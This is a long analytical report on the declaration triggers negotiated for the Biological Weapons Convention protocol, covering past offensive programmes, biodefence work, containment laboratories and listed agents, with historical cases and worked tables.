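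The table compares the three periods in the August 2000 draft with the single period in the composite text. Each cell shows whether a state would have had to declare the programme.

| Offensive programme | 1925 to the Protocol | 1946 to the Protocol | 1975 to the Protocol | Composite text: 1946 to the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, ended 1945 | Yes | No | No | No |
| United States, ended 1969 | Yes | From 1946 | No | From 1946 |
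| Soviet Union and Russia, ended 1992 by Russia's account | Yes | From 1946 | From 1975 | Only up to 1975 |
| South Africa's Project Coast, begun 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Little of the Soviet and South African work would have had to be declared even if it had been described as defensive. The negotiators hoped to finish before a review conference in November 2001, and the composite text required at least two years between the protocol's opening for signature and its entry into force. The ten-year period for declaring defence work, which ran back from entry into force, could therefore hardly have begun before late 1993. By then the Soviet programme had officially been over for more than a year, and South Africa had been winding down Project Coast.

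The closing date could also have meant that similar work was treated differently. Iraq ratified only in 1991, so its weapons work of the 1980s would have been declarable, but Soviet work from the same years would not. Kazakhstan, which inherited a large Soviet weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, did not join the Convention until 2007. Because the January 1999 draft covered activities on a state's territory during the relevant period, Kazakhstan might have had to declare a plant that Russia could leave out. It could have replied, however, that the programme had never been its own.

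There was a serious reason to stop at the date of joining: offensive work before then did not breach the Convention, so a government could admit to it without admitting to a violation. VEREX had already concluded that no nation would declare a prohibited activity as such. If the Protocol had required governments to declare violations within 180 days, a government in breach would most likely have lied or stayed out, and a Protocol without Russia would have lost much of its value. Pearson and his co-authors evidently accepted this closing date, since they wanted the heading changed to match it.

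Even a false declaration under the August 2000 draft would have been useful, because other governments could have held it against the state that made it. Under the composite text, a state could have filled in the form correctly without disclosing decades of illegal work. Ministers who took office after a programme had ended might also have been willing to disclose what their predecessors hid, and the August 2000 draft would have obliged them to do so. It was the better rule on its merits, but Russia might not have signed it. Rissanen (2001), in *Chair's "Composite Text" Receives Mixed Reaction*, reported that Russia found "a number of unacceptable positions" even in the composite text when delegations first discussed it in April 2001.

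The March 1997 draft approached the same history less confrontationally. The proposed form for non-defence facilities included a question about whether the site was, or had ever been, involved in a weapons programme. The question had no closing date and would have applied to any former weapons plant that met one of the annual triggers. The state would have been answering about a building and its uses, which is easier than stating that it had broken a treaty.

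### What Form F has produced

The voluntary Form F has no closing date, so it covers more than the binding declaration would have. The United States and the United Kingdom used it to describe offensive programmes they had ended before the Convention took effect. In the 1990s, only a minority of members submitted returns under the confidence-building measures in any given year. A state that has answered once can later report that it has nothing new to declare.

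The declaration form's most important result came in 1992, when Russia, under President Boris Yeltsin, reported an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992, and so acknowledged 17 years of work in breach of the Convention. This is the best evidence that a state will sometimes admit to a violation. It is weaker evidence that the form itself works, because Russia had a new government after the Soviet collapse, and Britain and the United States already knew a good deal about the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had described it after defecting to Britain in 1989.

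The United States and the United Kingdom thought Russia's return on the Soviet programme incomplete. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to a series of visits to one another's facilities, starting with non-military sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely over access to military sites. The United States has since complained that Russia's annual returns do not show satisfactorily whether it destroyed the products of the Soviet programme or converted them to peaceful use. Since 2021 it has also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

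Form F has no procedure for settling such a dispute. The composite text might not have provided one either, even for the years it covered. Brugger describes the text's clarification process, which could eventually have led to a visit, as a way to resolve doubts about *annual* declarations, but states would have declared past programmes in their initial declaration.

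## Current biological defence programmes

The Protocol would have required each state to report on its current biological defence work every year. Few delegations objected to this in principle. The parties already exchanged similar information voluntarily, and Canada and Italy had both favoured a stand-alone defence trigger. Defence laboratories employ people who know how to handle dangerous agents, and a government has a respectable reason to keep outsiders away from them, so a weapons project would be easier to hide there than in a civilian plant such as a brewery.

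Negotiators still could not agree on a rule for declaring defence programmes. Tóth held informal consultations on the issue on 7 May 2001, five weeks after issuing the composite text. Rissanen (2001) reported in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that Tóth found "wide gaps" between delegations.

### Lawful work that resembles weapons work

The Convention allows states to keep agents and toxins for protective purposes, so a government may study how an attack would work in order to defend against it. Its scientists need something to test masks, detectors and vaccines against. They may grow a dangerous organism or release a harmless one into the air, as a weapons team might. Other governments will find it hard to tell defensive work from weapons work, and will be more suspicious if they learn of the laboratory from a defector or a newspaper than if its government had declared it.

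Governments also have good reasons to say little about this work. A list of the agents that a defence laboratory studies reveals which ones it has neglected, and test results for protective equipment show where it fails. Even the European Union, which wanted more disclosure than Tóth proposed, acknowledged that "no country would accept that its security should be reduced by excessive transparency". When the United States rejected the Protocol in July 2001, one reason it gave, quoted by Dando and Whitby, was that the draft would put national security at risk.

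Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, thought the Protocol protected secrets well enough. In *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, she pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already covered facilities handling toxins, including some in the American defence programme. This is a fair reply for toxins, but it does not settle the matter for bacteria and viruses, which that convention does not cover.

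### The programme and its laboratories

Negotiators could protect some secrets by treating programmes and facilities separately, because a state could then declare a programme without declaring every facility in it. Declaring a facility would have revealed more and made the site eligible for a random visit by the Protocol's inspectors, although the host government would have decided how much they saw.

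Delegations found declarations of defence programmes easier to accept than declarations of facilities. In July 1997 both were in brackets. By February 2000, the entry for the appendix on current defence programmes on the contents page of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's rolling text had only the words "and/or activities" in brackets. The appendices for declaring facilities and for listing those that took part in defence work were still entirely in brackets. The programme appendix was nine pages long, and the appendix for declaring facilities, which also covered civilian sites, was 39.

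### Whose defence work counted

In March 1997 the heading of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft section on defence read "[military] [biological] defence programmes [against biological weapons]". If negotiators had kept "military", a state could have left out from its declaration work that it ran through a health ministry, a civilian research council or an intelligence agency. Nearly all the facilities that Canada's survey counted under military microbiology were non-military, which suggests that the word might have excluded a large share of relevant work.

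By April 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group had a draft definition that began "Programme designed to detect and assess". It defined programmes by their purpose, regardless of which ministry funded them. Purpose is harder to check than funding, but under this definition a government could not avoid declaring a project by moving it to another department.

Deciding whether to cover contractors and universities posed a similar problem. Defence ministries buy much of their research from outside, so a rule limited to government laboratories would have let them place their most sensitive projects with a company without declaring them. But if every contract had counted, a university group with a small grant to improve a sensor would have had to fill in the same form as a national defence laboratory. Negotiators could deal with this by including outside bodies and setting a minimum size.

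Defence scientists also do much of their testing with simulants, harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones. A site that used only simulants would have had nothing to declare under a trigger based on listed agents. Yet a field trial with a simulant can show much about a state's ability to spread an agent, and a production trial can show whether it could make one. The defence trigger depended on the purpose of the work, so it could cover simulants without listing them.

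The United States wanted to limit declarations to research and development, for national security reasons. Other delegations replied that the difference between permitted and prohibited work was so small, especially in defence, that states should declare everything. The US limit could have excluded field tests of finished equipment and the manufacture of vaccines for troops.

Delegations also disagreed about size. Some countries wanted every defence facility and activity declared, while others wanted to leave out the smaller ones, according to Brugger in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. Rosenberg wrote that the United States had objected to the stronger measures its allies first proposed, mainly because of the criteria for declaring defence facilities. She also wrote that the United States had demanded the limits on activity and size in Tóth's text. Rosenberg was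 campaigning for the Protocol and wanted to convince Congress that the American complaint about its weakness was unfair, but her account is consistent with the position Rissanen reported.

### The rule in the composite text

Tóth's text defined "national biological defence programmes and/or activities". Pearson and colleagues called the definition a useful addition. "National" covered civilian as well as military bodies, and "activities" served the same purpose as in the rule on past programmes. Each state would have had to declare every year whether it had any such programmes or activities.

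A state that declared that it had a current biological defence programme would have summarised the whole programme. Tóth told delegations that the summary had to cover "all activities, not just research and development". The state would have described the programme's general objectives and main elements, and summarised its research, development, testing and evaluation.

Accounts differ on whether the declarations would have covered production. Pearson and his co-authors listed it among the elements a state would have had to summarise, whereas France told the Ad Hoc Group that it would have liked the declarations to go further and perhaps cover production. Both could be right if the general outline included production but the more detailed summary of the work did not.

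The next step was to choose which facilities needed their own declaration, starting with those that worked on pathogenicity or virulence (how organisms cause disease and how severely), toxinology (the study of toxins) or aerobiology (the study of organisms in the air). According to Rissanen's summary, a state would have declared every such facility with 15 person-years of effort or more than 15 staff. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. The staff count mattered where people worked part-time. Twenty scientists who each spent half their time on defence would have added up to only ten person-years, but their laboratory would still have exceeded the staff limit.

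States with fewer than ten such facilities would instead have declared the largest ones, which together accounted for 80 per cent of the total effort. Without this alternative, a country with several small laboratories might have had none to declare.

A lower limit applied to facilities that these tests left out. If one did experimental work with more than two person-years of effort or more than two staff, the state would still have had to report it "for the sake of transparency", though probably in much less detail. A comparison of the drafts, printed in the same journal issue as Rosenberg's article, shows that the composite text had a full declaration form for facilities under one paragraph of the rule and only a "listing" for those under the next. This would explain why Brugger described the smaller facilities as exempt from declarations. States would not have had to report efforts below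 this limit, such as one person following the scientific literature.

The table applies these limits to two imaginary programmes in which everyone works full-time, so staff numbers and person-years are the same. All the facilities do the kinds of experimental work listed in the rule.

| | Large programme | Small programme |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | 14 | 4 |
| Person-years at each | 200, 90, 60, 40, 30, 25, 20, 20, 18, 16, 12, 6, 3, 1 | 12, 5, 2, 1 |
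| Total person-years | 541 | 20 |
| Test that applies | 15 person-years or more | Largest facilities making up 80 per cent, or 16 person-years |
| Full declarations | 10 | 2 (those with 12 and 5) |
| Caught only by the lower limit | 3 (those with 12, 6 and 3) | None |
| Not reported individually | 1 | 2 |

The state with the large programme would have fully declared the sites responsible for 96 per cent of its effort. But its 12-person laboratory would have needed only an entry on a list, while the small state's five-person laboratory would have needed a full declaration. Rissanen reported fears that the rule would treat states with large and small programmes unequally. In a joint statement, ten countries, including Brazil, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Africa, called for triggers, among them those for defence, to apply uniformly.

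If the cut-off at ten facilities counted every facility doing the named kinds of work, a state could also have reduced its full declarations by adding a laboratory. A state with nine laboratories of 14 people each would have had to declare eight of them in full to reach 80 per cent. With a tenth laboratory of the same size, it would have moved to the 15-person test and had to declare none in full. All ten would still have appeared on the list, but a government that wanted to avoid visits could have benefited from dividing its programme into small units.

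A rule based only on proportions would have had a different weakness. Suppose a country had a central defence laboratory with 40 staff and three university groups of three people each. The state would have declared only the central laboratory, because it accounted for 82 per cent of the effort. The composite text's lower limit would at least have put the university groups on the list.

The European Union regretted that Tóth had concentrated on only some of the relevant activities. Work on detectors, protective clothing or decontamination would not by itself have required a facility declaration, however many people did it. Leaving out such work was a reasonable way to protect secrets about equipment, and the four kinds of work that Tóth chose are closer to what a weapons programme needs, although they did not include production.

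### Declaring quantities in ranges

For each defence facility it declared in full, a state would also have reported how much biological material the facility held. "Biological material" meant agents and toxins on the Protocol's lists that the facility used for defence. The state would have given a range, such as up to 10 grams or 10 to 50 grams, so that it did not have to reveal the exact amount.

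Brugger described two figures, the total amount the facility had possessed during the previous calendar year and the largest amount present at any one time. For example, a laboratory that held eight grams in January, destroyed them, and obtained another eight grams in July would have reported a yearly total in the range of 10 to 50 grams and a peak of up to 10 grams. If facilities had only had to report their stock on 31 December, a laboratory could have disposed of its stock before the count.

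Tóth called these ranges "transparency thresholds", a confusing name because moving from one range to the next would not have made anything illegal. The ranges were meant to let other governments ask questions, for example about why a laboratory that usually reported a few grams had moved up several ranges.

The figures would have been fairly crude because they combined all the listed agents and toxins at a site. Ten grams of one material can be far more dangerous than ten grams of another, so two laboratories with the same total might have presented very different risks. The figures would also have excluded simulants and unlisted agents.

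Russia and some other states proposed that any facility, whether or not it did defence work, be legally allowed to keep small amounts of listed agents. Most delegations opposed this. A permitted amount would have given honest laboratories certainty that the Convention does not offer, but it would also have protected small stocks held for hostile purposes. Assassinations of the kind linked to Project Coast require far less material than a battlefield weapon.

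Tóth's text neither granted nor denied a right to keep agents, so the Convention's test of purpose did not change. Inspections and other parts of the Protocol would have had to establish whether a declared stock was legitimate. This approach was better than the Russian proposal because a government could not have defended a suspicious stock by citing its weight alone.

### Three secret American projects

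On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the Protocol, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* on three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a copy of a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb for spreading biological agents. In Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, had set up a small production plant in Nevada with commercially available equipment, to learn whether someone else could do the same unnoticed. Both projects used simulants. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

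The US government maintained that all three projects were defensive and lawful. It had not mentioned them in its annual returns under the confidence-building measures. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason the government had rejected the Protocol.

The table compares the projects with the defence trigger in the composite text. It leaves aside the separate triggers for production and genetic modification.

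| Project | Would the programme summary have covered it? | Would the trigger have required a facility declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Yes, as testing, if the government accepted that CIA work was part of national defence activities | Possibly, as aerobiology, if the site was large enough |
| Bacchus | Probably, as production or as a test of the threat | Probably not in full, but perhaps an entry on the list |
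| Jefferson | Yes, once the work had begun | Probably, if a large defence laboratory did the work |

Clear Vision shows why the choice between "military" and "national" mattered. The CIA is a civilian agency, so a trigger limited to military programmes would not have covered the project. Under Tóth's wording, the United States would have found it hard to argue that a test meant to help the country prepare for a biological attack was not a defence activity. But it could have described the test in the summary as "assessment of delivery threats", and other governments would have learned little from that.

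The American government also had a reason to be vague, since officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether Clear Vision was legal. Article I's ban on weapons and delivery equipment, unlike its ban on agents and toxins, makes no exception for protective work. Officials who defended the project did so partly on the ground that the bomblet lacked parts it would have needed to work as a weapon.

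Bacchus is the hardest of the three for the facility rule to capture. The plant made organisms, and production was not one of the four kinds of work that triggered a full declaration. Its team also seems to have been small. If more than two people did experimental work there, the lower limit might have put the site on the list, but the listing would not have shown that it was a trial production plant. The report on quantities would not have revealed this either, because the plant made simulants, which were not listed agents.

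Jefferson fitted the rule better because changes in an organism's ability to overcome a vaccine clearly fall under pathogenicity and virulence. A laboratory that already had more than 15 people on such work would have needed a declaration anyway. But the experiment was only a plan when the newspaper published its story, and annual declarations covered work in the previous calendar year. Other governments would have had no right to advance notice, and might have waited more than a year to see any mention of an experiment that began in January.

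Under the composite text, other governments would therefore probably have learned the sites of one or two of the projects, with a general phrase about each. The text would not have guaranteed disclosure of the details that caused the controversy, but saying nothing at all would have breached a binding rule.

### What governments report today

The voluntary form is still in use. In the second part of Form A, states say whether they have a national programme of biological defence research and development, and those without one submit what the United Nations text calls "a null report". This distinguishes a government that denies having a programme from one that has not answered.

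Only about half of the Convention's members have submitted returns in recent years, and some returns are open only to other members. Published returns show how far defence work extends beyond the armed forces. The American returns describe programmes in several departments, including Homeland Security and Health and Human Services as well as Defense. A trigger limited to military work would now miss a large part of the American effort. The British programme, by contrast, centres on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down.

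The form's main heading still refers to research and development, the limit the United States wanted in the Protocol, so it leaves the same gap for production and testing. No international body checks the returns. Outsiders can compare answers from year to year, but they cannot tell from the form whether a classified project is missing.

Form A also differs from the composite text in which facilities it covers, because it applies to any facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to defence, whatever its size. A laboratory with four staff who all work on defence would need its own entry, whereas under the composite text it might only have appeared on a list. A state could reasonably leave a research institute out of Form A if 20 of its 1,000 staff studied virulence for the defence ministry, since 2 per cent is not a substantial share. Under the composite text, a state with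 ten or more such facilities would have had to declare the institute.

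## Maximum-containment and high-containment laboratories

The first part of Form A, which the Arms Control Association traces to a 1986 agreement, covers civilian and military maximum-containment (BL-4) laboratories. States also report any they control abroad.

The Protocol would have made this voluntary report a legal duty, and some delegations wanted to extend the duty to high-containment (BL-3) laboratories. In spring 2001, Brugger reported that the negotiators agreed on declaring maximum-containment laboratories but were still divided over high-containment ones.

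### Why BL-4 could stand alone

There were very few BL-4 laboratories, so a list of them would be easy to check. When the Netherlands and Italy surveyed their own facilities in the mid-1990s, the Netherlands found none and Italy found three.

A BL-4 laboratory is also easy to recognise. In July 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group was considering definitions that listed its physical features and working procedures. People and supplies enter through an airlock or similar barrier. Staff change all their clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. Filters clean the air before it leaves, and waste passes through a steriliser with a door at each end. Scientists work with sealed safety cabinets or wear ventilated suits, and anyone in a suit takes a chemical shower before leaving.

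A maximum-containment (BL-4) laboratory is expensive. It is also hard to keep secret for long, because specialist firms have to design and equip it and neighbours often object to it. Under the composite text, the head of the Protocol's organisation could have asked a state to declare a facility that seemed to meet a trigger. A state with an undeclared BL-4 laboratory would have had few grounds to dispute the request.

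One of the 1999 definitions left open whether a laboratory had to be designed "and" used, or designed "or" used, for the most dangerous agents. Japan finished a BL-4 laboratory in western Tokyo in 1981, but residents objected, and until 2015 its scientists worked there only at BL-3. Japan would have had to declare the laboratory throughout those 34 years under the "or" wording, but not under the "and" wording.

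A state could have declared a BL-4 laboratory without revealing its purpose. Vector, a Siberian institute that belonged to Biopreparat, had maximum-containment laboratories and combined open research on viruses with secret weapons work on smallpox. The BL-4 rule would have required the Soviet government to declare Vector, but the government could have described all the institute's work as public health.

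### Three definitions of BL-3

Officials already disagreed about which laboratories worked at BL-3, and the July 1999 proposals contained three competing definitions. The first relied mainly on published standards, such as the World Health Organization's 1993 manual, with an alternative based on what the rooms could safely handle. The second covered rooms designed or used for agents in the third of the manual's four risk groups, if the rooms also had certain protective features. The third covered any room that met the manual's requirements for air pressure, access, and the treatment of exhaust air and waste.

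The second definition also raised the question of whether the risk to livestock should count. Foot-and-mouth disease very rarely infects people, but it spreads so fast among livestock that Britain requires its highest level of animal-disease containment for the virus. A laboratory that studies it may therefore have elaborate barriers even though its staff are in little danger. Delegations had not settled the question, so the words "or animal" were in brackets in the proposals for both BL-3 and BL-4.

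All three definitions of BL-3 required protective features, so a laboratory that handled dangerous organisms without them would not have counted as a high-containment laboratory. One of the proposals for BL-4 would have avoided this problem if negotiators had kept the word "or", because it would then have covered any room used for agents in the highest risk group, whatever its equipment.

### From one phrase to three rules

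In July 1997, the rolling text covered both high-containment and maximum-containment facilities in a single bracketed entry, although Britain's survey had already shown how many sites would have to be declared under a BL-3 trigger.

Delegations also disagreed about who should bear the burden of declarations. Brugger explained that developing states wanted it to fall mainly on developed states, which had most of the world's biological facilities. A broad BL-3 trigger would have had that effect, because BL-3 laboratories are expensive and most are in rich countries. Developed states wanted to declare only the facilities "most relevant" to the Protocol, which would also have exempted many of their own laboratories from declaration.

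The composite text had a separate rule for each level of containment and a third for plant diseases. According to Pearson and colleagues, Article 4 of the composite text would have required each state to declare every year:

1. all maximum-containment facilities;
2. high-containment facilities "which exceed 100 m2" and had produced vaccines, done other specified production, or genetically modified an agent or toxin on the Protocol's list;
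3. containment facilities for plant pathogens with a working area above 100 square metres.

The rules for maximum containment and plant pathogens closely followed the rolling text of February 2001, so the main compromise was in the rule for high containment. Pearson and his co-authors welcomed that rule's narrower focus on production and genetic engineering. According to Brugger, developed countries would still have declared more facilities than developing ones, but Rissanen reported that China called Tóth's treatment of several issues, including the triggers, "one-sided".

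Pearson and his co-authors counted high-containment laboratories smaller than 100 square metres among the facilities "of very little relevance". They described the limit as applying to working area, which presumably excludes offices. A site with two separate BL-3 suites of 60 square metres each would have exceeded the limit if the suites counted as one facility, but not if they counted as two. The definitions of "facility" under discussion in 1999 could have supported either reading. One version relied on an identifiable boundary and a single administration, which would probably have joined the suites, while another could have applied to individual rooms.

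Plant diseases needed a separate rule because the BL scale mainly measures danger to people. A fungus that ruins wheat may be harmless to the scientist studying it, so a laboratory could have a low biosafety level and still be relevant to a treaty that bans attacks on crops. Containment at such a laboratory protects the surrounding fields. The 1997 candidate trigger had covered only sites that had plant quarantine capacity and also produced plant inoculants or biocontrol agents. Pearson and his co-authors mention no such production requirement in the composite text. If there was none, a government institute with a large quarantine greenhouse would have had to declare it even if its staff only examined imported plants for disease.

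### Applying the high-containment rule

The table applies the rule to three invented BL-3 laboratories. Each did the described work in the previous calendar year.

| Laboratory | Larger than 100 m²? | Specified production, or modification of a listed agent? | Declared under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic laboratory of 600 m² that tests patients' samples | Yes | No | No |
| Research laboratory of 80 m² that modifies a listed agent | No | Yes | No |
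| Vaccine unit of 150 m² | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The diagnostic laboratory is the largest of the three, but it does neither kind of work that the rule required. Its exemption depended on the word "specified". Diagnostic laboratories often grow an organism from a patient's sample to identify it, and one definition of production in the July 1999 proposals covered the cultivation of biological agents "by any means", so ordinary hospital work could have counted as production. A footnote to the same proposals recorded the view that the draft trigger already had clauses to exclude purely diagnostic facilities.

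The result for the 80-square-metre laboratory is the least satisfactory. A size limit makes more sense for large-scale production, which needs room for equipment, than for genetic modification, which a research group can do in a small space. This laboratory is also the only one of the three that certainly works with a listed agent. But the state might still have had to declare it, because the separate trigger for work with listed agents covered certain forms of genetic engineering.

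The vaccine unit meets both conditions. As Pearson and his co-authors summarised the rule, only genetic modification had to involve a listed agent, so the state would have had to declare the unit even if its vaccine protected against an unlisted disease. The unit would have been lawful, but it combines production equipment with good containment, which had worried Pearson in 1997. If the unit made no vaccine for a year and did none of the other listed work, the state would presumably not have had to include it in the next declaration, even though its equipment had not changed.

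If any of these laboratories had been BL-4, the state would have had to declare it whatever its size and work.

### Caution is not intent

The main objection to containment triggers is that containment shows how much a laboratory's operators worry about their workers and neighbours, not what they intend to do or whether they could make a weapon. A government willing to put its staff at risk can avoid the trigger by working without filters and airlocks, but a public-health laboratory that follows the safety rules cannot.

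Iraq's Al Hakam plant is the clearest example of a facility that a containment trigger would probably have missed. Iraq produced biological agents for weapons there before the 1991 Gulf War, with little of the containment that Western experts would have expected, and later told United Nations inspectors that the plant made animal feed. The trigger would probably also have missed the American Bacchus project, which grew only harmless organisms and so did not need high containment.

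The United States made a broader version of this argument when it rejected the Protocol. It said that almost any facility doing biological work "of any magnitude" could be diverted to weapons, and that the Protocol selected facilities for declaration "almost arbitrarily". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied that the negotiators had deliberately concentrated on the most relevant facilities instead of listing every possible one. This is a good answer for BL-4 laboratories, which are few and handle exceptionally dangerous agents. It is less convincing for the 100-square-metre limit, because a laboratory of 95 square metres is no less relevant than one of 105, although any size limit has this problem.

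Containment was also only one trigger among several. On paper, a violator that worked without containment would still have had to declare its facility if it combined work on a listed agent with specified production equipment, certain genetic engineering or certain aerosol work. Other triggers covered vaccine plants, some other producers and defence programmes.

However, outsiders would have found these other triggers harder to check. A foreign government may learn about a BL-4 laboratory from a building contractor or a scientific paper, but it cannot easily find out what the staff of an ordinary building keep in the freezer. A reckless violator would therefore have faced only the triggers that were easiest to ignore undetected.

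Even a state that violates the Convention has reasons to use containment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but the outbreak made Western governments far more suspicious that the Soviet Union was violating the Convention. A state that wants to keep a weapons programme secret for many years needs to prevent such accidents, especially if the disease can spread from person to person. Containment is therefore some evidence of capability, though it does not show whether a laboratory is used for weapons or medicine.

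The composite text also addressed much of the public health complaint. Most BL-3 laboratories that only diagnosed or studied disease would not have had to declare under the high-containment rule. Medical laboratories at BL-4 would still have had to declare, but there were few of them, and the voluntary form already covered similar information. Declared facilities could also have received random visits, which Brugger described as limited to three in any five years, with a team of at most four people and 14 days' notice. Pearson and colleagues noted that the host state would have decided how much the visitors saw.

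In *A Tough Call*, Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther thought the composite text would improve compliance "among the willing". The BL-4 trigger fits this description well. It would have given an honest government a simple way to account for its most alarming laboratories, and given others a reason to ask questions if a laboratory was missing from its declaration.

Containment is now a poorer guide to where relevant work takes place. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, controls on equipment for making biological agents used to focus on items such as high-containment facilities and fermenters. Scientific advances have since increased the number of agents of concern and widened the range of facilities that work with them.

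### How many laboratories there are now

BL-4 laboratories have become more common since the 1990s, but there are still few enough to list by name. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project, led by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 in operation worldwide and 18 planned or under construction, in 27 countries altogether. The composite text provided for 60 to 90 random visits a year to declared facilities of all kinds. Visiting each of the 51 laboratories as often as the text allowed would have required about 31 visits a year.

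Much of the early growth was in the United States, which spent heavily on biological defence after the anthrax letters of 2001. In *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets*, Alan Pearson (2007) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told a congressional hearing about the recent expansion of American high-containment research. At the same hearing, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the number of BL-4 laboratories in the country had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. It also found that no federal agency knew how many BL-3 and BL-4 laboratories there were in total.

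The auditors could count only BL-3 laboratories that had registered to work with certain dangerous agents and toxins. That number rose from about 400 in 2004 to more than 1,300 in 2008. Graham Pearson's lower estimate had been 1,400 declarations worldwide under all the Protocol's triggers combined. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one American facility may contain several registered laboratories. The auditors' count also left out BL-3 laboratories that handled only unregulated organisms, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Even so, a stand-alone BL-3 trigger would soon have produced far more declarations than the Protocol's planners expected. The rule in the composite text would have covered fewer laboratories, but the number is unknown because nobody has published a count of American BL-3 laboratories by floor area and type of work.

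In June 2026 the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) described a panel discussion whose speakers stressed the need to keep pace with the continuing increase in the number of high-containment laboratories.

Differences in national definitions make it hard to compare these figures with the surveys of the 1990s. Russia numbers its groups of dangerous organisms in the opposite direction, so its Group I is the most dangerous. Countries also differ on whether a laboratory for animal diseases belongs in the highest category if the diseases pose little danger to people. Some laboratories call themselves "BL-3 plus" because they have added precautions to the usual BL-3 requirements, but no international standard defines the term. Global BioLabs counted 57 such laboratories in 2023. An official could have treated them as ordinary BL-3 laboratories or, with a generous reading of the rules, as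 something close to BL-4.

The international reference has also changed since the negotiators cited the 1993 edition of the World Health Organization's manual in their 1999 definitions. The United Nations' text of Form A refers to the latest edition. The fourth edition, published in 2020, no longer sorts laboratories into four numbered levels. It still describes maximum-containment measures, so governments can identify BL-4 laboratories much as before. For BL-3, it recommends choosing precautions according to the risk of the particular work, which may be better for safety but would make a BL-3 trigger harder to apply consistently.

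Adding up returns under the first part of Form A is not a reliable check on the Global BioLabs count, because many members send none and some returns are not public. These gaps may leave out fewer laboratories than it seems, since most countries have no BL-4 laboratory to report. Even a full set of returns would miss some laboratories, such as the BL-4 laboratories in Taiwan, which does not take part in the exchange.

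The form reveals much less about BL-3 laboratories. Since a 2011 revision, a state that reports no BL-4 laboratory also indicates the highest biosafety level in use on its territory, but it can do this with a tick and does not have to say how many laboratories it has or where they are. A state that reports a BL-4 laboratory can skip the question, so the United States and the United Kingdom can complete this part of the form without mentioning any of their BL-3 laboratories.

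## Work with listed agents and toxins

Containment triggers depended on the kind of building a laboratory occupied, while the listed-agent trigger depended on what its staff handled, which seems closer to the subject of a biological weapons treaty. An annex would list certain pathogens and toxins, and each state would declare the facilities that worked with them. Canada's survey had shown that this condition alone would cover about 750 Canadian sites, so delegations spent years arguing over which kinds of work should count.

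In one version of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's August 2000 draft, inspectors could make random visits to facilities declared under this trigger. A competing version limited such visits to defence and maximum-containment (BL-4) sites.

### A list for filling in forms

The composite text used the list to define which facilities a state had to declare and to set some of the questions on the forms for defence programmes and other declared sites. It was not a list of banned organisms. Pearson and colleagues noted that the text described the list as not exhaustive and added that unlisted agents could still be relevant. The last paragraph of the text's first article also limited the Protocol's definitions and criteria to its specific measures.

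Delegations had argued about this restriction for years. Some objected that defining terms from Article I of the Convention in the Protocol would amend the Convention without following the proper procedure. Others thought no verification system could work without such definitions. Tóth took two of his basic definitions directly from Article I and left out three others that had been in the rolling text.

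One proposal from the summer of 2000 would have made the list far more important by setting a "threshold quantity" for listed agents and toxins. This quantity could have differed by type of facility and even by country. A state whose facility held at least that amount would have had to notify the Protocol's organisation and justify the stock. Delegations did not discuss it at that summer's session, and they would have found it very hard to agree on different amounts for different countries.

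### How an agent got onto the list

The annex had separate lists for human pathogens (including those people catch from animals), animal pathogens, plant pathogens and toxins. The official in charge of definitions circulated separate papers on animal and plant pathogens in July 1996, according to the archive of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The criteria for choosing human pathogens included how severe the disease was, how easily it spread, whether doctors could prevent or treat it, and whether any country had developed the agent as a weapon.

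By early 2001 most of the list was settled. Tóth left the toxin list and the eight-entry plant list unchanged. The animal list was less advanced, so he proposed a compromise of six pathogens. He also had to decide which of the human pathogens still in brackets to include. For example, he included one species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, but left out another.

A laboratory that studied only the omitted species would have had nothing to declare under this trigger, while a similar laboratory studying a listed species might have had to submit a declaration. Any list produces some discrepancies like this, and lists also go out of date. In January 2025 the United States removed three species of *Brucella*, including both of these, from its own list of tightly regulated agents.

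The composite text allowed changes to the list. The Executive Council, a committee of member states that would have supervised the organisation's work, would have had to consider any proposed change against the criteria used to draw up the original list. A government that wanted to add or remove an agent would therefore have needed a scientific argument, although criteria such as severity leave plenty of room for disagreement.

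### Any work, or only certain kinds

The phrase "work with" had caused problems since 1996. In April 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group had two rival definitions of it. The broad one covered "any manipulations" of listed agents and toxins, including research, production, diagnosis, the study of treatments and the upkeep of culture collections (stores of living strains). The narrow one covered only manipulation or production that involved genetic modification techniques. A hospital that identified a listed bacterium in a blood sample would have been working with it only under the broad definition.

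The narrow version was gone by July, when a footnote to the BWC Ad Hoc Group's proposals recorded that some delegations still doubted whether the phrase needed a definition. The August 2000 proposals did not define it. The trigger itself now listed the kinds of work that might count, with brackets around the text still in dispute.

The opening words of the trigger could be read in two ways, depending on which bracketed words were kept. With all of them removed, a state would have had to declare every facility that had conducted "any activities" with a listed agent or toxin in the previous calendar year. This version was simple but would have covered far too many sites. Keeping the words "of the following" and the list of activities would have limited the trigger to those activities, but made the text longer.

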